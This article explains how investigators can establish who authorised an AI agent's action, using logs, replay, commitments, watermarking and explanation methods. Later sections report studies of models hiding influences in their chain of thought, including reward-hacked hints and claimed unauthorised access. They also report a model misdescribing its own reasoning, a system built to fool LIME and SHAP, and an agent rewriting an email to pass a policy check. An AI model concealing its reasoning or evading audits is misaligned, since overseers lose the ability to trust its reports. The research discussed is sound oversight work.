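# Retrospective and runtime accountability for automated decisions: establishing who authorised an AI system's action

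## Explaining, constraining and recording an automated decision

Accountability for automated decisions is the practice of establishing who must answer when software pays a bill, refuses a claim or files a report. It has two main forms. Retrospective accountability means reconstructing and explaining a decision after it has taken effect. Runtime accountability means that, at the moment of action, the decision is checked against stated limits and a record is made of who authorised it. Both ideas are older than today's language models, but they matter more now because of AI agents, which use a language model to take actions through software tools instead of only producing text.

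Suppose a finance manager tells an AI purchasing agent to "clear the overdue invoices". The agent pays fourteen of them. One is for $48,000, and the money goes to a bank account that somebody entered in the supplier's file the day before. Company policy requires prior approval for any payment above $10,000. The supplier may have switched banks, or somebody may be committing fraud.

An investigator now has to ask what happened, why the system did it, whether the rules permitted it, who gave the permission, and whether that person knew what they were permitting.

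The bank statement shows most of what happened. The reason for the payment is harder to establish. The agent may have selected every overdue invoice without consulting the approval policy, or a forged email may have misled it. Whether the rules permitted the payment depends on the policy and on whether an approval exists. Who gave permission depends on what each person had the power to authorise. The manager gave an instruction, but may have had no power to approve $48,000, and whoever connected the agent to the company's bank account also gave it a kind of permission.

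The manager's knowledge is the hardest thing to establish. "Clear the overdue invoices" could come from someone who had read all fourteen and meant every one, or from someone who thought there were three small ones. The trace, which is the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, would be identical in both cases because the manager gave the agent the same instruction without saying what they knew. Investigators cannot tell which case occurred unless another record survives, such as a log of the manager opening the list.

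Technical work on agents tends to leave out what the manager understood. *Right to History* (2026) proposes verifiable records of what agents do, so that people can know what happened, prove it to outsiders and verify that the agent stayed within its bounds. Those are good aims, but an organisation could meet all of them without finding out what the manager understood. *The three year test*, from the business school IMD, points out that a complete audit trail can still leave open who understood what was happening and who accepted responsibility for it.

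### What accountability requires

In ordinary use, "accountability" has a broad meaning. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

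In the invoice case, the forum could be the company's audit committee, or a court if the supplier sues. The actor is the manager or the company, not the purchasing agent, which can produce a justification on request but loses nothing if the forum rejects it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states that an AI agent is not an agent in law. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) notes that scholars developed frameworks like Bovens's for people and organisations, and concludes that an agent's action must be reliably traceable to a definite legal principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts.

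Explanation, logging and control each contribute to this relationship, but none of them constitutes it. An explanation is what the actor gives the forum. A log provides material for the forum's questions, as open government does for Bovens, who calls transparency a prerequisite of accountability but says it is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine what an institution discloses. Control is broader, since it includes orders, budgets and spending limits that direct conduct beforehand, and a person can obey a spending limit without explaining their conduct to anyone.

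Bovens also holds that accountability is retrospective by nature, with actors accounting to a forum after the fact. Taken strictly, that makes "runtime accountability" an odd phrase, since a check that blocks a payment is control. The phrase is worth keeping for checks that leave evidence a forum can use later, because that evidence makes them part of accountability.

The amount of evidence the forum needs depends on whom it wants to hold to account. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people in a large organisation contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to tell who did what. The $48,000 payment involved many people, including the manager, the author of the approval policy, the administrator who set up the agent and the clerk who changed the bank details. A forum can hold the organisation itself liable, or call its head to answer for everyone. It can also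 pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, though Bovens thinks this is hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. Finally, it can judge each person by their own contribution. A court deciding whether the company still owes its supplier $48,000 can treat the company as one body and may never need to ask what the manager knew, but a disciplinary panel deciding whether to dismiss the manager will almost certainly need to ask.

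Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* adds three requirements to those Bovens sets: authority to intervene, a real opportunity to contest the outcome, and the capacity to correct the process that produced it. It suggests asking which of these would grow if an organisation used an AI system a hundred times as much. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies a similar standard to individual actions, asking whether an outsider can trace each one from authorisation through execution and evidence to a remedy, or whether the record is scattered across separate logs, policy pages and support queues.

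### Limits at the time and explanations afterwards

What an investigator can do with a decision depends largely on whether anything constrained the agent when it acted and whether anyone can explain the decision afterwards, and either can be true without the other.

| When the agent acted | Afterwards | What the investigator has |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Explicable | The limit in force, evidence that the payment respected it, and a reason for the payment |
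| Constrained | Inexplicable | The limit and the evidence, but no reason why the agent chose this invoice |
| Unconstrained | Explicable | A reason for the payment, and nothing to show that anyone allowed it |
| Unconstrained | Inexplicable | A bank statement and people's recollections |

A written policy counts as a constraint here only if software enforces it. If the $10,000 rule appeared only in a staff handbook, the purchasing agent was unconstrained. The investigator might then find an excellent explanation for the payment (the invoice was 40 days late, and the agent ranked invoices by lateness) but still not know who permitted it. If a named director had set an enforced limit, it would be easier to establish who permitted a payment within that limit, even if the agent's choice was opaque.

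The advantage disappears if the constraint leaves no record. *Right to History* argues that researchers and companies "have built the policy layer but not the evidence layer". One of its examples is LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, whose function for pausing an agent produces no verifiable history. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a related weakness in approvals given over chat. An approval in Slack can change what an agent may access, but the message stays in a separate workspace where people can edit it, delete it or let it expire. After a few months, the evidence of what someone authorised may no longer match what the software enforced.

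### Standing permission and approval of one payment

An authorisation is a decision to allow one particular action or a class of actions, made by someone with the power to make it. Permission given in advance for a whole class is called a standing authorisation.

Company law has long accepted both general and specific authorisation. The US statute set out in the Federal Reserve's *Section 13—Periodical and Other Reports* requires companies with registered securities to maintain internal controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to assets follow "management's general or specific authorization". So the finance manager did not need to approve each of the fourteen invoices for the payments to be proper, provided that a general permission existed and covered them.

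*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) tries to make "covered them" exact. It defines a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without asking:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is everything the agent could do, and an action a belongs to the envelope D only if it passes four tests: semantic (σ), evidentiary (ε), procedural (π) and institutional (ι). For the $48,000 payment, these might be whether the manager's words referred to this invoice, whether there is good evidence that the new account belongs to the supplier, whether the required approval took place, and whether the person behind the instruction had the authority to give it. The agent acts if the action is inside the envelope, must ask if it is at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain if it is outside. Software often has to estimate the answers from natural language or incomplete evidence, so a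 second version of the definition uses probabilities and requires more confidence as the stakes rise. The formula is only as good as those estimates, and an instruction like "clear the overdue invoices" provides very little information for making them.

*Provable Authority* (2026) sets out a protocol for proving who may approve what. In its worked example, an employee called Jane delegates payments to an agent, with a list of approved vendors and limits of $5,000 and $25,000. A routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor falls within the delegation. The agent may only propose a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, which needs Jane's approval of that exact transaction plus a second approver. Jane's approval does not change the standing delegation, so the same limits apply to the agent's next proposal, and nobody can later cite the $50,000 payment as proof that the agent had authority for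 large sums.

An approval may also be valid when someone gives it but no longer authorise the action once the relevant facts change, as *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the manager had approved the $48,000 invoice two days before the payment, the change of bank account in between would put that approval in doubt.

### Credentials, hashes and signatures

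A language model by itself only produces text. To pay an invoice, it produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as "send payment", and gives an amount and an account number. The program around the model reads the tool call and passes it to the bank along with a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that a program presents to show that it may use an account.

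Much confusion about authority starts with the credential. If the agent uses the manager's credential, the bank's records will show the manager paying fourteen invoices. *Artificial Id* (2026) therefore argues that holding a user's credential is not enough evidence that the user authorised a particular action. An investigator also has to know which agent started the action, what authority the user had delegated to it, and which part of that delegation covered what it did. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it has permission to take, and adds that permission at one step does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent allowed to read a contract might not be allowed to email it, and an agent allowed to read a supplier's new bank details might not be allowed to send money to that account.

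A record of the right facts is of little use if someone can rewrite it. Two standard tools help with this problem. The first is a hash, a short string of characters that a public function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing $48,000 to $43,000 in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file, so an auditor who holds the hash of the original payment instruction can tell whether the instruction on file is the original.

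A digital signature links a file to the holder of a private key, which is paired with a public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed that exact file. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, count the integrity of records among five conditions for a sound audit and rank signed records highest, because an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that made them. A valid signature shows only that a person or program used the private key, and the key's owner may never have read the file.

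### Committing to a rule before deciding

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gave an early statement of the runtime idea. It argued that publishing source code would not make automated decisions accountable. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from reading its code. If a tax authority publishes its audit triggers, evaders learn to avoid them. And a person who has read the published rule may still not know whether the authority used it in their case.

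They wanted procedural regularity instead, meaning proof that an organisation applied the same rule in every case and fixed it before knowing whom it would affect. Their main tool is the cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The organisation runs its rule through a function that produces a short string, the commitment, and an opening key. It publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, and keeps the rule and key secret. The string reveals nothing about the rule. If a dispute arises, the organisation gives the rule and key to a court, which checks them against the string. Finding a different rule and key that match the string is computationally implausible, so the organisation cannot substitute a more flattering rule afterwards.

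The full scheme uses separate commitments to the rule, to the inputs in a particular case and to the outcome. It joins them with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, the proof shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. Suppose the company had committed to "hold any payment above $10,000 that has no approval". For a $48,000 invoice with an empty approval field, that rule gives "hold". The commitment would not stop the company from paying the invoice, but the company could not produce a valid proof for "pay". For payments that did follow the rule, it could prove compliance to its bank or auditor without disclosing the threshold, which would be useful to a fraudster.

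Kroll and colleagues used the example of the lottery that allocates about 50,000 US permanent resident visas a year. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and the 2012 round produced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. The State Department's software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. Publishing the applications would have exposed the applicants. Under the proposed redesign, the department would commit to its code well in advance, commit to the applications it received, take a random starting value from a source it did not control, and publish a proof that the code and data gave the announced result.

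Other researchers have since taken up the approach. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to secret surveillance orders, so that judges, police and companies can show that they acted consistently without alerting the targets. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents. It proposes that trust should rest on a certificate the system produces for each action when it decides, and not only on an audit assembled afterwards.

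A proof of procedural regularity does not show that the rule was good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, made a version of this objection in reply, arguing that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes that no constraint on the code can remove. Nor does the proof show whether the inputs were true. A dishonest lottery operator could add fictitious applicants, which Kroll and colleagues concede is technically difficult to rule out. In the invoice case, a commitment can prove that the approval field contained "approved" before the money moved, but not that the manager had looked at the invoice.

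The method also needs a program that anyone can rerun exactly, with every outside influence captured as an input. This is hard to achieve for a language model reading a live inbox but easy for a payment limit. For agents, it therefore makes sense to commit to the limit and the approval it requires, rather than to the model's reasoning. All of this must be in place before the decision. Kroll and colleagues insist that their techniques cannot fix a badly designed system after the fact, and a company that committed to nothing before its fourteen payments went out has to work from whatever records survive.

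## Reconstructing an agent's action from logs, replay and surviving output

Suppose three records of the $48,000 payment survive: the agent's trace, the bank's log and the edit history of the supplier's file. An investigator can sort the entries by time to get a good account of the morning. The agent read the list of overdue invoices at 9:14, looked up the supplier's account number at 9:15 and sent the money at 9:16.

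Suppose that at 9:10 the manager phoned the finance director, who has the power to approve large payments, and the director looked at the invoice and agreed to it. The manager then typed the instruction and the agent made its tool calls. If the manager had typed the same instruction without phoning anyone, and the agent had made the same tool calls, all three records would match character for character, even though nobody had approved the payment.

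### One record, many histories

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, writes the surviving record of an agent's run as R = C(τ), where τ is the run and C(τ) is what the recorder captured of it. Suppose τ also includes phone calls and conversations, and that the action was approved in history τ₁ but not in τ₂. If C(τ₁) = C(τ₂), any method that works only from R must give the same answer for both histories, so an answer of "approved" or "not approved" will be wrong for one of them.

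The investigator needs a record that would differ between the two versions, such as the phone company's list of calls, though even that would show only that a call took place. A cleverer method or more detail of the same kind would not help. The two versions would still match even if the company had logged every tool response in full, with timestamps to the microsecond.

*TraceCompiler* (2026) recovers login tokens that were masked in logs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. It does this by running the logged calls again, which works because the simulator always responds to the same calls in the same way. The director's approval, however, cannot be inferred from the invoice, the account number or the state of any software, because the director could have looked at all of it and refused.

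Conventional audit logs record effects, such as requests to a service or changes to a database, and *Faramesh* (2026) argues that they cannot show why a system allowed an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. It gives three reasons for the gap: different systems log events in formats that are hard to match up, agents in the middle of a chain drop or summarise the original task, and some logs expire before anyone checks them. The $48,000 payment falls into this gap if the agent's credential was valid and no record connects that invoice to a decision by someone with the power to approve it.

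### What an auditor needs for a verdict

Nian and colleagues try to say exactly what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible conclusion. They write the conclusion as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Each part depends on a separate condition.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | What it requires for the $48,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | The amount, the account and the invoice |
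| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | Any refusals, retries and approvals before the money moved |
| ν, "comply" or "violate" | Policy checkability | Every fact on which the $10,000 rule depends |
| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the payment back to the person who started it |
| σ, the protection of the evidence | Evidence integrity | A way to detect later edits to the record |

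A log can meet one condition and fail another. It might list all fourteen payments but record only "send payment: success" for each. Nian and colleagues would give that log a perfect score for coverage, because every action appears in it, and a score close to zero for fidelity, because the amounts and accounts are missing.

Nian and colleagues illustrate lifecycle coverage with an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. They propose measuring the share of such phases that appear in the record, but concede that the measure does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. This is the whole difficulty with the invoice, because its trace has no approval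 phase and either account of what happened at 9:10 would explain the gap.

They also claim that an agent system must be auditable in this sense to be accountable. That is too strong for the liability of a whole company, because a court can settle that without any trace, but the claim is more convincing when applied to finding the person or component at fault.

### One missing field

The framework's most useful result concerns rules that software can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior user approval", which Nian and colleagues call structural policies. Checking a structural policy π against a record L returns comply, violate, or ⊥, which means the record doesn't contain enough information to tell.

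Let F_π be the set of fields needed to decide the policy, and let S_π be the steps in the run whose records could supply them, including any approval steps. The proposition is that if at least one field in F_π is missing from the records of every step in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥. This follows because a decision needs every field in F_π, and the auditor can only use fields that appear in those records. Nian and colleagues themselves call this "not a deep result".

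Take the company's $10,000 approval rule, and compare what it needs with what the log stores:

- needed: amount, payment time, approver, approval time
- stored: tool name, amount, account number, payment time, result

The log has no field for an approver or an approval time, so the outcome is ⊥ however many entries it holds. The outcome is the same for every large payment the agent has made, including those the director carefully approved. A director who did approve a payment therefore cannot use the log to prove it, so the gap harms honest staff as well as protecting careless ones.

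Because these fields are missing, the log also cannot show whether a payment complied with other approval rules that apply to it. For example, the company may require the approver to be someone other than the requester, two approvers for payments above $25,000, or a new approval after a week. Invoices below $10,000 are not affected, because the amount alone shows that the approval rule does not apply to them.

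The absence of an approval from a log does not always prove that no approval was given. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows when it does, using an invented firm which states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's written policy requires a signed-in user to approve a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway keep separate logs.

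The records match for one email. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered the approved attachment to the approved recipient. For a second email, the agent's chat interface logged a click on "confirm", but the server's log is complete for the period and contains no permission. That email broke the policy, and one such case is enough to contradict the firm's claim. For a third email, the agent's log records no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so Zhao classes the case as undecidable.

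No record of permission survives for the second or third email. The verdicts differ because the auditor has a complete copy of the log where permission would have been recorded for the second email, but not for the third. Similarly, if the purchasing system had a compulsory approval field and it was empty for the $48,000 payment, the company would have good evidence of a violation. If the system had no such field, it would provide no evidence either way.

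The proposition applies to a given record L, and investigators can sometimes enlarge L by finding an email from the director, a calendar entry or a scribbled note. Nian and colleagues allow for this by holding that later analysis cannot recover a field if it was left out of every entry and left no trace in the surviving content. Their framework does not help investigators decide how much weight to give a scribbled note. It covers only rules that software can check, and they have not yet used it for a complete audit of a deployed system. Adding the field in advance takes little time by comparison. They measured a pre-execution check that stores a decision with each tool call, and it took a few milliseconds.

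### Running the agent again

An agent is a program, so an investigator might hope to run it again and watch. For the second run to be informative, the company needs to have kept a good deal:

- the exact model version, because a provider may change the model behind a name without notice, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns
- the full prompt, including hidden instructions and the definitions of the tools
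- the documents the agent retrieved and anything it had stored in memory
- every tool response, including the supplier's file as it stood at 9:15
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of words
- the surrounding program, which interprets the model's output and decides when to stop
- the hardware and the batch, meaning the other requests the server was processing at the same moment

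Logs can misstate a run's settings, even in a study designed around replay. Khatchadourian found that the logs recorded a sampling setting of zero for runs on Anthropic's models, although the requests had omitted it and the provider's default had applied.

In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI trading agents and asked whether a reviewer could use the records alone to reconstruct a decision's inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. No study recorded all five. They also ranked ten kinds of evidence by how often studies recorded them. The agent's own stated reasoning came first, human approvals and overrides came eighth, and replay on identical inputs came last.

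The investigator also has to choose whether the agent uses live tools or stored responses during the replay. With live tools, the purchasing agent would look for overdue invoices and find that somebody had already paid them. Stored responses avoid this problem until the agent makes a tool call it did not make in the original run, because that call has no stored response.

### Why identical prompts give different outputs

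A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

Replaying a prompt often does not reproduce the original output, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large open model at that setting. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and the answers diverged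 further after that.

Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one the model picks. The answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server was, and an investigator is unlikely to be able to recreate those conditions months later.

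Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a program for running models on a server. Over 50 trials, one test gave 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every test gave a single output in deterministic mode. A company that runs its own model can make exact replay possible if it turns on deterministic mode before the payment.

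Customers of a hosted model have less control. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes repeatedly sending the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks. The token probabilities fluctuated between these identical requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive to small rounding differences, because an early one can change all the reasoning that follows.

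### Same decision, different path

Different wording may not matter if the agent still does the same thing. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested this by running GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented financial cases, half of them compliance alerts and half data errors. The score is the share of runs that match the most common result for their case, averaged over the cases with complete records.

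| What the runs had to match on | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, so the bottom row is close to the minimum. Some of the variation is harmless, since the strictest comparison counts a reworded explanation as a difference, but some of it changes what the agent knew. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes using slightly different terms across runs. One run found nothing, and the other two found a record of 50 similar cases.

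The earlier *Replayable Financial Agents* contains an example closer to the invoice. Claude Sonnet 4 handled a trade with a negative price three times and decided each time to quarantine it, but it called the tool for escalating the case to a human in only one run. An investigator of the $48,000 payment wants to know whether the agent asked a person, and here that varied between runs.

Ren and colleagues point out that when a replay differs from the original, an auditor cannot tell whether chance, a new model version or a changed input caused the difference. Agreement between runs can also mislead. In a further test for *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian took 48 runs whose records agreed perfectly with their repeats and deleted the same tool calls from each record. The records still agreed perfectly, even with every call deleted. Comparing them with a second log, written as each tool finished,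 revealed all the deletions. Similarly, if a company's recorder always leaves out the approval step, the record of every replay will leave it out too.

### What a successful replay would prove

Suppose the company has kept everything needed for the replay, and the agent pays the $48,000 invoice in 100 runs out of 100. A freak output is then an unlikely explanation for the original payment, and the agent will probably do the same thing next month unless somebody changes the setup. But the replay only shows what the system tends to do when it receives this instruction and these files. The finance director takes no part in it, so the result is the same whether or not the director agreed to the payment at 9:10.

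Replay can give slightly better evidence of approval if the agent's behaviour depends on it. An investigator could run the agent 100 times with an approval message in its inbox and 100 times without one. Suppose it pays 98 times with the message and twice without. The original payment then multiplies the odds that the agent had received such a message by 98/2, or 49. If it pays 98 times with the message and 97 times without, the multiplier is about 1.01, and the payment is almost no evidence of approval. An agent that never consults the approval policy will pay about as often without the message as with it.

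Even a multiplier of 49 supports only the conclusion that the agent received something it treated as an approval, which could have been a forged email. Running the experiment properly requires the inbox, and an investigator who still has it can read the messages directly instead.

Ren and colleagues keep evidence of authorisation separate from evidence from replay in their model record for a fictional order of 1,000 Nvidia shares. One entry states that the order passed a check against a 3,000-share limit and that the head of the trading desk approved it. The reviewer adds the replay result later in another entry.

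### Tracing authorship from the text alone

Sometimes there is no log to replay because someone has pasted an agent's output into a report or an email without the names and timestamps. For such cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents implicit execution tracing, a method that identifies which agent wrote each part of a text.

Each agent in a team has its own secret key. As the agent writes, software makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern set by the key and the preceding words. The change is small and did not significantly affect scores in arithmetic and school mathematics. An auditor who holds all the keys can later slide a window of 64 tokens along the text, score each window against every key, and mark a boundary where the best-matching key changes.

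The researchers tested the method on teams of four, five or six agents, which passed messages along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. Each of the nine combinations of team size and layout had 484 samples. From text with no names attached, the method assigned between 0.818 and 0.867 of the tokens to the right agent. This was far better than two language models that tried to work out which agent wrote what by reading, which scored below 0.33. The best method without embedded signals reached 0.766. The new method did somewhat better than older watermarking schemes, which reached 0.842 when adapted so that each agent had its own key.

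A second experiment tested a harder task, identifying which agent caused a failure. It used Who&When, a collection of transcripts from failed tasks in which annotators have marked the agent at fault. The researchers removed the agents' names and had a language model look for the agent at fault using three search procedures. Without embedded signals, the model named the right agent in 4.17% of cases with one procedure and never with the other two. When implicit execution tracing restored the names first, accuracy rose to between 21.51% and 24.45%.

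The low baseline is unsurprising, since the model cannot name anyone from a transcript with no names. The more informative comparison is with intact transcripts, on which the same procedures found the culprit between 33% and 54% of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in diagnosing the failure, even when the transcript includes everyone's name. These percentages also measure something different from the token scores in the first experiment, so the drop from about 0.8 to about 0.2 does not show how large an effect removing the names had.

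Every agent must use its key while it writes, because the signal cannot be added to existing text such as last month's emails. The auditor must also have the registry of keys. The researchers assumed that the agents cooperate and did not test the method against people who try to forge or remove the signal. Ordinary editing also weakens the signal. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered token accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and translating the text into Chinese and back lowered it by more than five.

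The invoice file might contain a long note saying that finance has reviewed the new bank account and approved the payment. If the company had given its agents keys, an auditor might be able to show that the purchasing agent wrote the note itself, which would make it much weaker evidence of approval. A note reading "approved, urgent" would probably be too short to test. If a long note carried no agent's signal, a person or a program without a key might have written it, or someone might have reworded an agent's text. The finance director has no key, so the method could not show that the director wrote the note. Nian and colleagues list policy checking among the things this kind of recovery does not support.

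## Why an explanation of a decision does not show who authorised it

The investigator of the $48,000 payment could ask for an explanation instead of continuing to look for records. An engineer might work out which facts led the agent to pay this invoice, and find that the most important was that it was 40 days overdue. If asked why it paid, the agent might write that the invoice was overdue and the supplier was on the approved list. The finance director might tell the audit committee that the company owed the money and that paying it avoided a penalty.

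These are different things, though people call them all explanations. The engineer describes causes inside the software. The agent produces more text, which may not match those causes. The director gives a justification in Bovens's sense, because the director can face consequences if the committee rejects it.

None of them shows that anyone with the power to approve $48,000 did so before the money left at 9:16. The director could defend the payment on its merits even after first learning of it from the auditors.

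### Working out why a lender refused a loan

A loan decision is small enough to explain by hand. Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a score:

s = 40 + 10i − 15m

Here i is monthly income in thousands of euros and m is the number of missed payments in the past year. The software refuses anyone who scores below 60. Maria earns €3,000 a month and has missed one payment, so she scores 40 + 30 − 15 = 55 and the software refuses her.

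A feature attribution divides the gap between Maria's score and a reference score among the inputs. If the reference applicant earns €4,000 and has missed no payments, that applicant scores 80, which is 25 more than Maria. Her income accounts for 10 × (3 − 4) = −10 of the gap and her missed payment for −15, so the missed payment was the bigger reason.

Most models are too complicated for this subtraction. SHAP, a widely used tool, adds the inputs in different orders and averages the effect of each one. LIME, another widely used tool, makes many slightly altered copies of Maria's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's outputs for applicants similar to her.

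A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have reversed the decision. Maria needed five more points. An income of €3,500 would have been enough, and so would a clean payment history, which would have given her 70.

Now suppose that only the lender's credit committee is authorised to set the cut-off. The committee voted for 50, but an administrator typed 60. Maria should have got her loan. Her attribution is still −10 for income and −15 for the missed payment, and the counterfactual is still €3,500. Both describe the software correctly, and both would be the same if the committee had voted for 60. The calculations use only the formula, the cut-off in the software and Maria's data, not the committee's vote.

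Some systems take an approval as an input. If the purchasing software had an approval field, an attribution might show that the word "approved" in that field caused the software to release the $48,000. Somebody would still have to find out who typed it and whether they had the authority to do so.

### Choosing the explanation

The main reason Maria was refused depends on the reference applicant. If the lender compares her with a typical successful applicant, who earns €5,000 and has missed no payments, she scores 35 points lower. Income now accounts for 20 of those points and the missed payment for 15, so income becomes the main reason, though neither attribution is wrong.

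Different explanation tools can also give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often disagreed and that practitioners resolved the disagreements with ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method. A lender that chooses its tool and reference after a complaint therefore has some freedom to choose the reason it gives.

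A lender can also build a model to deceive the tools, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both tools probe a model with altered copies of real people's records, and many of these copies look unlike any real applicant's record. The researchers trained a detector to spot the copies, and their system applied a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to suspected probes. In one test on German credit data, the discriminatory rule decided by gender alone, but the explanations could point to a harmless feature instead. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

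That attack is several years old, and tool makers can defend against it, for example by generating more realistic copies. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general problem. It covers methods, such as SHAP, whose contributions add up to the full gap, as Maria's do, and whose attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. The paper proves that, for reasonably flexible models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. Maria's formula is simple enough to escape this result, but a neural network generally is not.

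### Asking the system for its reasons

A language model's explanation of what it did can be fluent enough to seem like good evidence and still be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared one such explanation with measurements of the model's internal activity. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by running two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the correct answer, it instead described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

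Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This might seem more trustworthy than an explanation requested afterwards. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

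Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using a hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. One kind of hint was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned using that hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't disclose the hint than when it did.

The researchers also trained models in settings where they were rewarded for choosing the hinted answer, even if it was wrong. The models learned to choose it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

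These rates affect how much an investigator can infer when an agent's reasoning does not mention a possible influence. Suppose the investigator initially puts the chance that a forged email influenced the purchasing agent at 50%, then finds no mention of the email in the agent's reasoning. If the agent discloses real influences 25% of the time and never invents one, the chance falls only to 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or about 43%.

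Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers attributed much of this to models leaning towards one answer and then arguing for it. The rate of these contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced its answer, so Claude's low rate here does not conflict with its 25% on hints.

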